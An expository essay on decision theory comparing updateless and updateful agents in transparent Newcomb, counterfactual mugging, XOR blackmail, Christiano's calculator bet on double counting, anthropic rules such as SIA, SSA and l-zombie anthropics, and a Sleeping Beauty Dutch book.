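### A visible million, a coin and a bomb

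A comment on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes Parfit's hitchhiker as equivalent to transparent Newcomb. Being in town corresponds to seeing the million, and paying the driver to leaving the $1,000 behind. The contents of the box depend on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so an agent that forgets selectively sets them aside and takes one box, as an updateless agent would. Schwarz counts taking one box among the recommendations of functional decision theory that he calls "insane".

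In counterfactual mugging, the coin flip doesn't depend on the choice. Omega's request doesn't either, since Omega asks for the money on tails regardless of its prediction. The prediction does depend on the choice, but it leads to a payment only on heads. The agent therefore takes into account that the coin landed tails, values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, and refuses. In Demski and Garrabrant's card game, Alice would also take into account that her card is low, because the deal didn't depend on how she plays. She would show the card, as an updateful player would.

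Selective forgetting matters more for the AI investor that receives a letter demanding $100 million. The letter's arrival depends partly on whether the investor would pay, but the scandal doesn't. Once the investor sets the letter aside, the probability of a scandal is 0.4% whether or not it pays, so it refuses, as an updateless agent would.

Selective forgetting is much less moderate in Bomb than these results may suggest. The bomb and the predictor's note both depend on what she predicted you would do, so they are downstream of your choice. If you forget them, you take Left, as an updateless agent would, and burn. Yet you would refuse to give Omega $100 for the sake of a world that had a prior probability of one half. Anyone drawn to selective forgetting because it seems to avoid sacrifices for ruled-out worlds should find this hard to accept.

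In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the agent hasn't observed anything downstream of its choice, so it has nothing to forget. The outcome depends on whether it cuts the incoming links and how it draws the graph. Suppose the graph contains a single decision, "Does my algorithm pay when Omega asks?" Setting this to "yes" settles both the payment and Omega's prediction, so the agent compares $9,900 with $0. Suppose instead that paying on heads and paying on tails are separate decisions, both downstream of the agent's general way of reasoning. An agent that has seen heads and cuts the link into its present choice learns nothing from that choice about what it would have done on tails. It refuses to pay, to save $100, and if it reasons the same way on tails, it gets nothing. An agent that leaves the link in place pays if p − q is greater than 0.01, the same condition as for an updateful evidential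 agent. An agent that cuts the link can therefore get the $9,900 only if it treats the two responses as one decision, and selective forgetting doesn't specify when it should do that.

In Hebbar's final version, the agent not only cuts the incoming links and forgets downstream facts but also never updates on any observation, because otherwise it could count the same evidence twice. This agent would pay Omega after an ordinary toss, since it never stops giving heads its prior weight. It can still respond sensibly to evidence through the bets it accepts, like the agent that watches balls coming out of an urn. An agent that never updates on being in town doesn't need to forget that it is there, so forgetting now matters only for facts that the agent has worked out by reasoning, which Hebbar still allows it to update on to some extent.

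### Excluding only the worlds that the choice doesn't affect

Another proposal, from an online discussion of evidential decision theory, sounds closer to ordinary updating. The agent excludes the worlds where its current decision has no effects and scales up the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Effects include any difference the decision makes through a prediction or another agent whose decision is correlated with it.

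In everyday cases, this often leads to the same choice as conditioning on what one has observed. Someone who sees rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella can exclude the worlds where it is dry, because her choice on seeing rain changes nothing in those worlds.

In counterfactual mugging, though, the agent can't exclude the heads world. Omega's reward there depends on what the agent does on tails, so the heads world keeps its weight of one half and the agent pays. In transparent Newcomb, the agent must also keep the worlds where the predictor left the box empty, even though it sees a full box, because the prediction depended on how it would respond to a full box. It therefore takes one box.

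In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has seen heads loses $100 in the heads world by paying, but gains $10,000 in the tails world, where Omega's prediction was about what it would do on heads. With a fair coin, paying is therefore better by $4,950 in expectation, as in counterfactual mugging, whatever the agent would have done on tails. It would pay after seeing tails for the same reason, so it gets $9,900 in both worlds. Unlike an updateful evidential agent, it would pay even if its two choices were uncorrelated.

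These are all the updateless answers, and a short calculation shows that this is no accident. Call a world unaffected if neither its probability nor its value depends on which of the available options the agent takes. Let K be the total that the unaffected worlds contribute to the prior expected value, and let m be the prior probability of all the other worlds together. If option a has the prior expected value V(a), then excluding the unaffected worlds and scaling up the rest gives

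V′(a) = (V(a) − K) / m.

K and m are the same for every option, so the options stay in the same order. For example, suppose the agent's prior gives a 20% chance that Omega never appears and the agent finds $50 in the street instead. Being disposed to pay is worth 0.8 × $4,950 + 0.2 × $50 = $3,970, and being disposed to refuse is worth $10. After the agent excludes the worlds without Omega, the values are $4,950 and $0, and paying is still better.

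One participant in the discussion concluded that it would be simpler to skip the step. An agent that performs it is updateless, even if it calls the step an update, and has the same trouble with a bad prior. If No-mega's reward depends on what the agent does after learning that No-mega doesn't exist, the agent's choice affects the worlds with No-mega, so the agent has to keep them.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

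Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega announces that the 10,000th digit of pi is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 when the digit was even. If the agent can't calculate the digit and initially thinks odd and even are equally likely, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 under that prior, as with the coin.

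Even a deterministic coin could have landed heads in a consistent world with a slightly different past. But if the digit is even, no consistent world makes it odd, so an updateless agent that pays gives up money for the sake of a world that was never possible. Before Omega's announcement, the agent couldn't see the contradiction because it lacked computing power, whereas with the coin it lacked information about the world.

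An agent that forgets selectively refuses to pay, because the digit doesn't depend on its choice. Hebbar says that his final version also refuses, unless the agent separately adopts a policy of setting aside what it has learned by reasoning. An agent that excludes only unaffected worlds would pay if its list of worlds included one where the digit is odd, since the reward in that world depends on its choice. But that leaves open whether an impossible world belongs on the list.

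In Hebbar's final version, it also matters how the agent learned the digit. Reading it from a calculator is an observation, so the agent doesn't update on it, but the agent may update if it works out the digit by reasoning. Taken literally, this means an agent can pay Omega after using a calculator and refuse after doing the calculation itself, even if it is equally sure of the answer both times. Hebbar calls the boundary "arbitrary and ugly", but doesn't know whether a better one exists.

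The agent could avoid this boundary by never updating on mathematical reasoning either. It would then have to keep its original probabilities for a mathematical fact even after the fact became as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. It could make sacrifices to benefit versions of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

It is also unclear what Omega is predicting. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Omega could simulate the agent, tell the simulated agent that the digit is even and see whether it pays. This prediction is well defined, because an agent can respond to an announcement that isn't true anywhere.

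But suppose the agent can check the digit. It can then follow a policy of paying only if the announcement is false. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent hears that it is even, finds that this is false and agrees to pay, so the real agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent confirms this and keeps its $100. It never loses anything, just like the agent that watched for a coin to move in an impossible way. Omega could stop this by altering the simulated agent's reasoning so that it too calculated the digit as even. But Omega would have to decide which parts of the agent's reasoning count as calculating the digit, and there is no generally accepted way to do that.

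An agent could try to justify paying without giving weight to impossible worlds by reasoning that it might be the simulated agent, wrongly convinced that the digit is even when it is actually odd. Paying would then help the real agent in a possible world. This works only if Omega predicts by creating such a deluded agent and the agent is unsure which one it is, so the argument doesn't help an agent that is certain of the digit.

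Leong's pi version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is easier to handle, because both payments happen in the actual world. An updateful evidential agent will pay as long as it thinks its response to the true announcement is evidence about how it would have responded to a false one. If it can't check the digit, this is no harder to believe than in the coin version. If it can check, it may respond differently to true and false announcements, and then one choice may no longer be evidence about the other.

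### A proof about death and $10

Hebbar also describes a person who, early in life and before hearing of updatelessness, finds a proof that they will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't upstream of dying. This is a mathematical form of XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both"). The AI investor's letter, which arrived only if either there was a scandal or the investor would pay, but not both, was an ordinary form of the same problem.

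An evidential agent burns the $10 because doing so is conclusive evidence that the agent won't die soon. Hebbar says that an agent also burns the money if it forgets downstream facts but leaves the incoming links in place, and that it keeps the money if it cuts those links too. With the links cut, supposing that the agent burns the money no longer changes the probability that it will die soon.

If the proof is sound, though, no consistent world contains someone who keeps the $10 and doesn't die soon. An agent that cuts the links still gives this outcome some probability when it considers keeping the money, so it compares its options partly on the basis of a situation it has proved impossible.

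Hebbar criticises causal decision theory for something similar. Suppose someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, the agent loses $1. The copies must all act alike, so exactly one press is impossible. Yet a causal agent that expects the other copies not to press concludes that it would be the only one to press, so it doesn't press and misses the $1,000. Hebbar finds this completely unreasonable. He admits that functional decision theory also considers impossible situations, but thinks it does so more reasonably in the cases he has looked at. The proof about the $10 is a difficult test of that claim, because the impossible situation there makes keeping the money look better than it is.

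Hebbar lists several ways to respond to the case and doesn't settle on one. Someone with strong evidential intuitions might burn the money. Someone else might keep it because burning it doesn't prevent death, or because, before they knew about the proof, they would have wanted to commit to keeping it. An agent might even leave its memories out of what it counts as present knowledge, and so regard itself as having actually made that commitment.

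One could also reject the case. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns how the two outcomes are connected from a trustworthy message. Under Hebbar's final version, the agent doesn't update on messages, so it would have to deduce the connection, and it is hard to see how it could unless dying depended on burning the money. This reply doesn't work for an agent that forgets selectively but otherwise updates as usual, because that agent could still learn of the connection from a message. Hebbar adds that we might want a decision theory to give the right answer even in a case that turns out to be impossible.

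### Why mathematical dependence is hard to define

To use any of these rules, an agent has to know which facts depend on its choice. With physical events, we can often change one thing and see what else changes, or at least describe such a change without contradiction. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows why this is harder in mathematics by supposing that 6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336. If the ordinary rules of arithmetic still hold, subtracting 1048 from both sides gives 6288 ≠ 6288. It follows that 0 ≠ 0, and then that no number equals itself. Alternatively, addition might work differently only for this pair of numbers, leaving most of arithmetic unchanged. The supposition doesn't determine which of these to imagine.

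An agent has the same problem when it supposes that its decision procedure gives an output other than its actual one. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent remain certain that it follows functional decision theory, whatever it supposes. He doesn't think they explain why it should hold that particular fact fixed.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* tries to measure how close an impossible theory comes to being consistent. Each theory gives every statement a truth value, and its quality is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A consistent theory has a quality of 1. The quality of a statement is that of the best theory containing it, so even a false statement about pi can have a quality. This measure runs into difficulty when Omega has to work out what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. A theory with the wrong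 digit must break at least one requirement, and even if the theory's quality is high, that requirement may still bear on the agent's own behaviour.

Hebbar hopes to infer the arrows from which facts are evidence about which others. For example, someone who hasn't calculated two distant digits of pi learns nothing about one from seeing the other. But once she knows that their sum is 17, she can infer from one digit being 8 that the other is 9. Because the digits are independent until she learns the sum, the sum is probably downstream of both. Two facts alone aren't enough to infer an arrow's direction, because they are correlated in the same way whichever direction it points. Hebbar acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but he expects the many connections among real facts to settle most of the directions.

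Hebbar proposes three ways to find these patterns. The most direct is to use the probabilities the agent already assigns to mathematical facts. This works while the agent is uncertain, but once it has figured the facts out, their probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and no longer show which facts depend on which. The agent then has to return to an earlier state of knowledge or somehow erase the arguments that convinced it, and Hebbar has no specific method for doing this. He also suggests using a logical inductor, whose probabilities at each stage of calculation provide a ready-made series of earlier states.

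His remaining proposal works even if the agent already knows all the facts. It relies on algorithmic mutual information, which for two strings of symbols X and Y is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces what is in the brackets. The result is large if X and Y have a lot of structure in common. Hebbar would count two mathematical facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less than proving each separately. Since people can be confident of a mathematical fact without a proof, he would extend this to heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it.

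A reader asked how this would represent negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. The reply was that proving one fact can't make another harder to prove. This is true, but an agent that is still uncertain also needs to know whether its choice makes a good outcome more or less likely, and shared proof structure alone doesn't show this. Hebbar also wants to check whether the resulting graphs match his intuitions about which facts depend on which.

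The agent in his final version starts with a guess at the graph and revises it until it matches the patterns of dependence. He says that a proper formalisation would not need the initial guess. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the guess is easy because the driver bases the rescue on whether the man will pay. The guess matters more with the proof about death and $10, where an agent that cuts the incoming links will burn the money if its graph has an arrow from burning the money to staying alive, and keep the money if it doesn't.

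## Does updating count the same evidence twice?

Hebbar's final version never updates on observations, because an agent that updates could count the same evidence twice when its choice stands for those of many others. Paul Christiano raised this problem for evidential decision theory in *EDT with updating double counts*. His example is an ordinary bet, with no predictor and no sacrifice for a world that the agent has ruled out. An updateful evidential agent accepts the bet at odds that most people would think absurd.

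### The calculator bet

Suppose you have no idea whether a mathematical statement X is true, so you give it a probability of 50%. You check it on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time, at random, and the display reads "true". A bookmaker then offers you a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs you $1,000 if it is false. You are now 99% confident in X, so the bet is worth

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01,

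and you should turn it down.

Christiano then adds two assumptions. The first is that the universe is large enough to contain N copies of you who face the same decision, each with their own calculator. (He finds this plausible, partly because some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply it.) The second is that you are impartial, so you care about the total that all the copies win and not about who wins it. Every copy whose display reads "true" has the same evidence as you and will bet if and only if you do.

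If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and together they win $0.99N by betting. If X is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", but each of them loses $1,000, for a total of $10N. An updateful evidential agent uses the 99% probability it has after looking at the display, so it values betting at

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N

and accepts. By the prior, betting is worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N,

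so an updateless agent refuses.

If the possible loss is L dollars instead of $1,000, the updateful agent accepts whenever 0.99 × 0.99 is greater than 0.01 × 0.01 × L. It will therefore risk up to $9,801 (99 × 99) to win $1, as would someone who is 99.99% confident. An agent that calculates with the prior will risk up to $99, as you would if you had no copies.

The updateful calculation uses the display twice. The display raises the odds of X from 1:1 to 99:1, and it also determines how many copies bet, since 99 times as many see "true" when X is true. The calculation from the prior uses only the number of copies, which is enough to give odds of 99:1.

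This result requires both of Christiano's additions. An agent that has no copies, or that cares only about its own winnings, has only one bet to count whether or not X is true, so it can update on the display and still refuse the bet.

One reader objected that an agent with these values isn't following EDT, because its utility depends on copies in different possible worlds rather than on a single outcome. Another reader replied that the copies live on distant planets in the same world, so their total winnings are part of a single outcome. The updateful agent is therefore counting only people who might actually exist, and it still bets at 9,801 to 1.

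### A world's weight in the decision

The calculation has a general form. When an impartial evidential agent decides whether to bet, each world w has the weight

P(w) × n(w),

where P(w) is the world's probability and n(w) is the number of correlated deciders in it who will bet if the agent does. The agent multiplies each weight by what one such decider would win or lose in that world, and bets if the sum is positive. A decider who is only partly linked to the agent counts as a fraction, equal to the difference that the agent's choice makes to the probability that this decider bets. This is the same p − q as in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

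If P is the prior, the evidence comes in only through n, but if P is already conditioned on the evidence, the evidence comes in through both P and n and is counted twice. This double counting can affect any theory that lets one choice count for many deciders. Someone asked Christiano why he had singled out EDT, and the answer was that the argument against updating applies to every non-causal theory. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar expects functional decision theory to have the problem too.

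A causal agent, by contrast, counts only its own bet, so it has to update to make use of the calculator. How much any agent updates here depends on how it reasons from the fact that it is the one who made an observation. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), an agent weights each world by the number of observers in it who have the agent's evidence. Since 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true, the agent gives X a probability of 99%. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) with a minimal reference class, an agent rules out only the worlds where nobody has its evidence. Somebody sees "true" whether or not X is true, so the probability of X stays at 50%.

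The table gives the most that each kind of agent would risk to win $1.

| | Causal: counts only its own bet | Evidential: counts every correlated decider |
|---|---|---|
| Updates by SIA | $99 | $9,801 |
| Updates by SSA, minimal reference class | $1 | $99 |

The post *Anthropics* concludes more generally that minimal-reference-class SSA leads to the best choices *ex ante* when combined with evidential decision theories, and that SIA does so when combined with causal ones. It favours evidential theories, and therefore minimal-reference-class SSA.

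### Whether updating is an input or a result

Christiano thinks an evidential agent must count its copies. If it cares about everyone like itself and their decisions match its own, it must care twice as much about a world with twice as many of them. Ignoring the number of copies would amount to giving up EDT, so he drops updating instead.

He defends this by asking what updating was supposed to achieve. In his view, the usual arguments for it rely either on counting the observers across possible worlds who would have made your observation or on showing that you will bet badly if you don't update. Both kinds of argument concern how to bet, and an evidential agent that starts from the prior already bets at 99 to 1. Christiano concludes that updating describes the result of the agent's calculation and shouldn't be an input to it. If "belief" means the odds at which you would bet, your beliefs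 are an output of EDT. Principles such as simplicity can still help you choose the prior.

DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, asks why such principles should apply to the choice of a prior but not to the choice of an update rule. He also objects that Christiano's approach makes people's beliefs depend on their decision theory and their values. People are usually unsure which decision theory is correct, so if EDT requires them to ignore the display and causal decision theory requires them to use it, they would have to decide how confident to be in X partly by deciding how much non-causal correlations matter. A selfish person could also update safely in cases where a generous one could not. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in this way.

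This is a good objection to the claim that the display gives you no reason to believe X, but Christiano's calculation doesn't depend on that claim. An agent could be 99% confident in X and still use the 50% prior when calculating what a choice is worth to all its copies. DiGiovanni would regard that as refusing to act on one's beliefs.

DiGiovanni's own answer is that the agent should accept the bet, unless it had a chance to commit to refusing before it saw the display. If the evidence makes one world much more likely, and the agent's choice also settles what many others do in that world, he sees no principled reason to ignore either fact. A commenter on his post compared this to making purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but needn't add it both times. Similarly, the commenter argued, you can account for the larger number of winners by raising the probability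 of their world or by multiplying the choice's effects there, but not by doing both. DiGiovanni replied that the comparison assumes SIA and EDT share a goal, when SIA concerns what to believe and EDT concerns what to do. He added that he isn't aiming for the odds that are best *ex ante*.

### The copies who saw "false"

One reader of Christiano's post thought that the agent should take the bet, since the number of copies who bet along with it is a real effect of its choice. For comparison, the reader imagined that the bookmaker offers everyone a bet on whatever their own display reads. The copies who see "false" can then bet on not-X, and they decide in the same way as you. If X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 each and the 0.01N with faulty calculators lose $1,000 each. If X is false, exactly the same thing happens with "true" and "false" reversed. In either case the total is

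0.99N − 10N = −9.01N.

The agent refuses, and its credence in X makes no difference, because the total is the same whether or not X is true. If the loss were L dollars instead of $1,000, it would refuse whenever L is above 99. Updating is now harmless, since the evidence can no longer affect the decision through the probability of X.

This reader took the comparison to show that the original bet is better, because the copies with faulty calculators no longer lose anything when X is true. Under the prior, though, the copies still lose about $4.5N on average. The loss is halved only because half as many of them bet.

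Another reader thought that the whole problem came from ignoring the copies who see "false". Counting them solves it only if the agent thinks that its choice is linked to the choices of people who saw the opposite result. That seems reasonable if the offers really are mirror images, since the word on the display would then play the same part in the reasoning as the wall colour did for the twins. But the link may not be perfect. Let c be the difference that betting on "true" makes to the probability that a copy who sees "false" bets on "false". The updateful agent then values the original bet at

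0.88N − 9.89N × c,

so it refuses if c is above about 0.09. Even a weak link is enough to stop it from taking this bet, but not to make its odds correct. When c is 0.5, the agent will still risk about $195 to win $1, nearly twice as much as it should. An agent that calculates by the prior will risk up to $99 whatever the value of c. By the prior, the bets of those who see "true" and the bets of those who see "false" each break even at 99 to 1, so adding them together doesn't change the odds.

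The link also has no effect if the bookmaker only takes bets on X. The copies who see "false" then have no bet worth considering, and the updateful agent again risks $9,801. Christiano seems to have had this sort of case in mind, because he mentioned possible correlations with people who saw something else and set them aside as irrelevant to the result.

Another comment describes how the same mistake could arise from training without anyone reasoning about copies. Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour came before a reward. Imagine N identical learners that play the calculator bet repeatedly, with the bookmaker choosing at random each time whether to make the offer to those who saw "true" or those who saw "false". Each learner's reward is the total that all of them win. When the calculator's majority answer is the one on offer, 0.99N learners bet and each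 receives a reward of 0.99N. When the minority answer is on offer, 0.01N learners bet and each receives −10N. The total reinforcement for betting is therefore in proportion to

0.99N × 0.99N − 0.01N × 10N,

which is positive, so the learners come to bet even though they lose money on average. Fewer of them are there to learn from a loss than from a win. If each learner's reward were only its own winnings, this problem would disappear.

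### Large worlds and small worlds

Updating double counts in the calculator bet because different copies see different displays. Suppose instead that every calculator runs on the same faulty design, so that there is a 1% chance that all of them are wrong together. If your display reads "true", so does everyone else's. You can then exclude the worlds where everybody saw "false", and in each remaining world all N copies bet. An updateful evidential agent values betting at

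0.99 × N − 0.01 × 1,000N = −9.01N

and refuses. The evidence affects the probability of X but not the number of copies who bet, so the agent counts it only once.

SSA with a minimal reference class gives the right odds in both versions. If the calculators fail together, the rule excludes the worlds where nobody sees "true". If they fail separately, it excludes nothing, because somebody sees "true" in every world. Almost any evidence also excludes nothing under this rule when the world is large and varied enough for someone to make every possible observation. An evidential agent using the rule then behaves like an updateless one. In a small world, or one with little randomness, the rule can exclude some worlds.

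A reader doubted that a large world makes this difference, because seeing "true" should exclude every world where *you* see "false". It does exclude them if the description of a world includes which observer you are. DiGiovanni calls this a centred world, and defines an ordinary world only by its objective properties, such as how many people see each display. Excluding the centred worlds where you see "false" makes X 99% likely, as under SIA, so the evidential agent again risks $9,801.

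In most decisions it doesn't matter whether minimal-reference-class SSA excludes a world, because your choices have no effect in worlds where nobody has your evidence. Transparent Newcomb is an exception. If you are the only person who ever faces the boxes, seeing the million excludes every world where the box is empty, so you take both. But suppose N copies of you face the same problem, and the predictor is right 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. A few copies will see a full box even if all of them are disposed to take both, so seeing the million no longer excludes any world. Taking one box is evidence that 95% of the copies have a full box, so an impartial agent takes one box, which is also the best policy according to the prior.

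The right choice in transparent Newcomb therefore depends on how many people far away are facing similar boxes. The reader who pointed this out thought it made the SSA step look strange and unnecessary, since the step usually doesn't change the agent's choice and, when it does, it leads the agent to take both boxes. Someone who thinks taking both is correct shouldn't be satisfied either, because the step gives that answer only in a small world.

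DiGiovanni's post also gives a case where minimal-reference-class SSA counts the evidence too little. You and nine other people sit in separate cubicles. God picks one of you at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, everyone does. Each person in red may accept a bet that wins G dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails. You see that you are wearing red.

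Before the toss, you have a 5% chance of winning the bet and a 50% chance of losing it, so G should be at least $10. Under minimal-reference-class SSA, you learn nothing from your jacket, because somebody wears red in either case, so the probability of heads stays at one half. If everyone in red decides exactly as you do and you care about them equally, you count ten losers on tails and one winner on heads, and you correctly ask for $10. But people with the same evidence may decide differently, perhaps for unconscious reasons. If your choice is linked to each of the others' choices with a strength of 0.5, you count only 5.5 losers on tails and accept $5.50. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/11, and with the same link you ask for $55. If you are selfish, or your choice has no link to the others', you ask for $10 under SIA and only $1 under SSA.

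DiGiovanni concludes that not updating isn't always better, even when judged by what is best *ex ante*. His case counts against combining minimal-reference-class SSA with EDT, but not against judging policies by a prior that includes the chance of getting a jacket. An agent that uses such a prior asks for $10 however strong the link is, for the same reason that the strength of the link to the "false" copies didn't matter in the calculator bet.

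### Making copies after a lottery win

Lukas Finnveden described a less believable consequence of SIA in the comments on *EDT with updating double counts*. You have $10, and you care only about how much money a particular charity receives. You can donate the $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. You can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of yourself in any state of mind.

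Finnveden's plan, which he calls "buy and copy", is to buy the ticket and make no copies if it loses. If it wins, you donate the $100 and then create 1,000 copies who are in the state you are in now, wondering whether to adopt the plan. If you adopt it, a winning world contains 1,001 people with your present evidence and a losing world contains one. Under SIA, the probability that you win is

(1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 10.01 / 11 ≈ 0.91.

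An updateful evidential agent therefore expects the plan to raise $91 for the charity and prefers it to donating the $10. The plan's expected donation under the prior is only 0.01 × $100 = $1. Making the copies ensures that many more people will be wondering whether to buy the ticket if it wins, but doesn't raise its chance of winning.

Finnveden considers this a fairly decisive objection to combining EDT with SIA, though he allows that some adjustment might save the combination. He later added that a similar scheme works against SSA, using a sure-loss argument, and credited Hebbar with the idea. Someone replied that the fault lies with EDT, not the update, because EDT always recommends the act that would be the best news, as it does in XOR blackmail. The plan doesn't affect the ticket, and a theory such as functional decision theory would take that into account. In a further reply, someone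 asked whether EDT ever makes this sort of mistake for reasons unrelated to updating.

In this example, the fault lies in combining evidential reasoning with updating by SIA. An evidential agent that uses the prior keeps its $10. So does a causal agent that updates by SIA, because even if it thinks it is probably a copy made after a win, adopting the plan can't cause a donation that has already happened. The plan appeals only to an agent that treats its choice as evidence about how many people share its position, and then treats being in that position as evidence of a win.

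### A proof of half the statement

Finnveden's other example shows that evidence from reasoning can also lead to double counting. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be independent mathematical statements, each with a probability of 50%, and let X be the statement that both are true, so X starts with a probability of 25%. You try to prove Y₁ and succeed, but you don't have time to try Y₂. The probability of X is now 50%, so it seems you should bet on X at odds of 1 to 1 but no worse.

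Now suppose you have many copies. Half of them tried to prove Y₁ and half tried Y₂, and everyone whose statement was true succeeded. You think that the people who proved Y₂ are in essentially the same position as you, so they will bet on X if you do. If X is true, both groups found proofs and both win. If X is false, Y₂ must be false, so only your group found a proof and only your group loses. Counting in groups, with a loss of L dollars per person for each dollar that could be won, you value betting at

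0.5 × 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 × L,

and you accept any L up to 2. By the prior, there is a 1/4 chance that both groups bet and win, and a 1/2 chance that exactly one group bets and loses. Betting is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 × L, so L should be no more than 1. A group that proved its statement and risked $2 per person to win $1 would lose money on average.

A reader pointed out that this has little to do with proofs. The same thing would happen if Y₁ and Y₂ were independent claims about physics and two teams ran a conclusive experiment on one claim each. What matters is which people the agent thinks it is linked to:

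| Most the updateful agent would risk to win $1 | Linked only to those with the same evidence | Also linked to the other group | By the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator bet, with mirrored offers | $9,801 | $99 | $99 |
| Proof of Y₁ or Y₂ | $1 | $2 | $1 |

Including the people with different evidence prevents double counting in the calculator bet but causes it here. An updateful agent therefore can't avoid double counting just by taking a broader view of its correlations, at least among the people betting on X.

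One participant in a discussion on *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* suggested a much broader view, in which the agent's choice is also evidence about how similar people elsewhere bet on unrelated questions. The agent has no information about the answers to those questions. In the calculator bet, suppose the agent thinks its choice is fully linked to the choice in one other bet, which has the same stakes and number of copies but a different statement and different displays. The agent hasn't seen those displays, so it values betting there at −4.5N. Together the two bets are worth 0.88N − 4.5N, or about −3.6N, so it refuses both. With enough unrelated bets like this, an updateful agent chooses almost exactly what is best by the prior.

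Finnveden thought this might be right, but he found it unsatisfying because it relies on the universe happening to contain many other small bets. If the bet on X were about five times as large as the other one, the updateful agent would accept both, since it would expect to gain more on X than it lost elsewhere. EDT would still recommend double counting whenever a decision was important enough to outweigh everything linked to it.

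Finnveden now thinks that an evidential agent should keep its prior and let new information change only which people it takes itself to be deciding for. He calls the results of updating "surely-avoidable accounting errors", and they trouble him more than most puzzles about EDT because they arise in such mundane situations. He thinks the argument against updating on proofs is somewhat weaker than the one against updating on observations, because "buy and copy" doesn't seem to have a mathematical counterpart and because the argument requires an agent to see itself as linked to people who proved something else.

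His conclusion leaves him with a problem. A real person doesn't have a complete and consistent prior, and constructing one takes a lot of reasoning. If updating on a proof leads to double counting, it isn't clear why the reasoning used to construct the prior wouldn't do the same. Someone replied that the reasoning an agent needs in order to follow EDT at all must be shared by everyone it is linked to. In Finnveden's example, the other group is linked to yours without having proved Y₁, so a proof of Y₁ can't be part of that shared reasoning. Finnveden thought this reply would work if all linked agents started from the same core beliefs, but he didn't think that was likely. Two agents could start from somewhat different beliefs and still decide similarly enough for the problem to return.

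### L-zombie anthropics

Minimal-reference-class SSA still lets an agent exclude a world because nobody there has the agent's evidence. *Operationalizing FDT* adopts a repair that goes further, which Hebbar describes as a variant of that rule called "L-zombie anthropics". An l-zombie, or logical zombie, is a person who could have existed but doesn't. Some program would compute everything this person thinks and does, but nobody ever runs it.

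If someone did run the program, it would produce the thought "I exist, so I can't be an l-zombie", just as a real person's brain does. The reasoning leads to this thought in every world, whether or not anyone there carries it out. So an agent that decides for every instance of its reasoning, real or merely possible, can't use the thought to rule out any of those worlds.

For example, suppose you are the only person who ever faces transparent Newcomb, and you see a full box. In the worlds where the box is empty, nobody sees a full one, but the predictor still worked out what you would do if you saw one. Under L-zombie anthropics, you keep those worlds at their prior weight and take one box. You would do the same in a large world, so your choice no longer depends on how many distant people face similar boxes.

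The drawback is that you can't conclude from your own experience that you exist. If the universe is too small to contain every possible person, most possible people are l-zombies, and without updating on your existence you would have to think you are very probably one of them. You couldn't appeal to the discoveries of physics, since many l-zombies would have the same apparent memories of them. Hebbar finds this fix philosophically suspicious, though he knows of no better solution.

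We can avoid this conclusion by letting everyone update on their existence and accepting that l-zombies will wrongly conclude that they exist. This mistake is usually harmless, because the decisions of a person who doesn't exist have no effects. It matters when a predictor acts on what that person would have decided, and those are the cases where updateful and updateless agents disagree. An agent could believe that it exists and still choose as though it might not, but it would then need to keep its beliefs about the world separate from the weights it uses to make decisions.

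L-zombie anthropics also doesn't handle proofs, because Hebbar's agent may still partly update on its own reasoning. The agent bets at 99 to 1 after reading "true" on a calculator. If it proves Y₁ itself and updates on the proof, it can still risk $2 to win $1 on X.

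## Sure losses over time and the authority of the earlier viewpoint

In the calculator bet, an updateful evidential agent loses money on average, but it still wins if X is true. Such an agent can also be offered a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that it would accept one at a time even though together they are certain to lose money. The Dutch books relevant here use the Sleeping Beauty problem, as Adam Elga formulated it in 2000.

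On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then make her forget that waking and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. She knows this arrangement, but every waking seems the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers say one half, because she knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing new. Thirders say one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. SIA leads to the thirder answer, since tails brings twice as many wakings. SSA with a minimal reference class leads to the halfer answer, since waking excludes neither heads nor tails.

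### A certain loss from acceptable bets

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses a pair of bets from Briggs (2010). Before Beauty falls asleep, a bookmaker offers her a bet on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet on tails. The amounts are in dollars, and e is a small sum that makes the bets slightly more attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2e | −15 + e |
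| Monday waking bet | −20 + e | 5 + e |
| Tuesday waking bet | none | 5 + e |
| Total | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

If Beauty takes every bet, she loses 5 − 3e however the coin lands. With e at $1, she loses $2.

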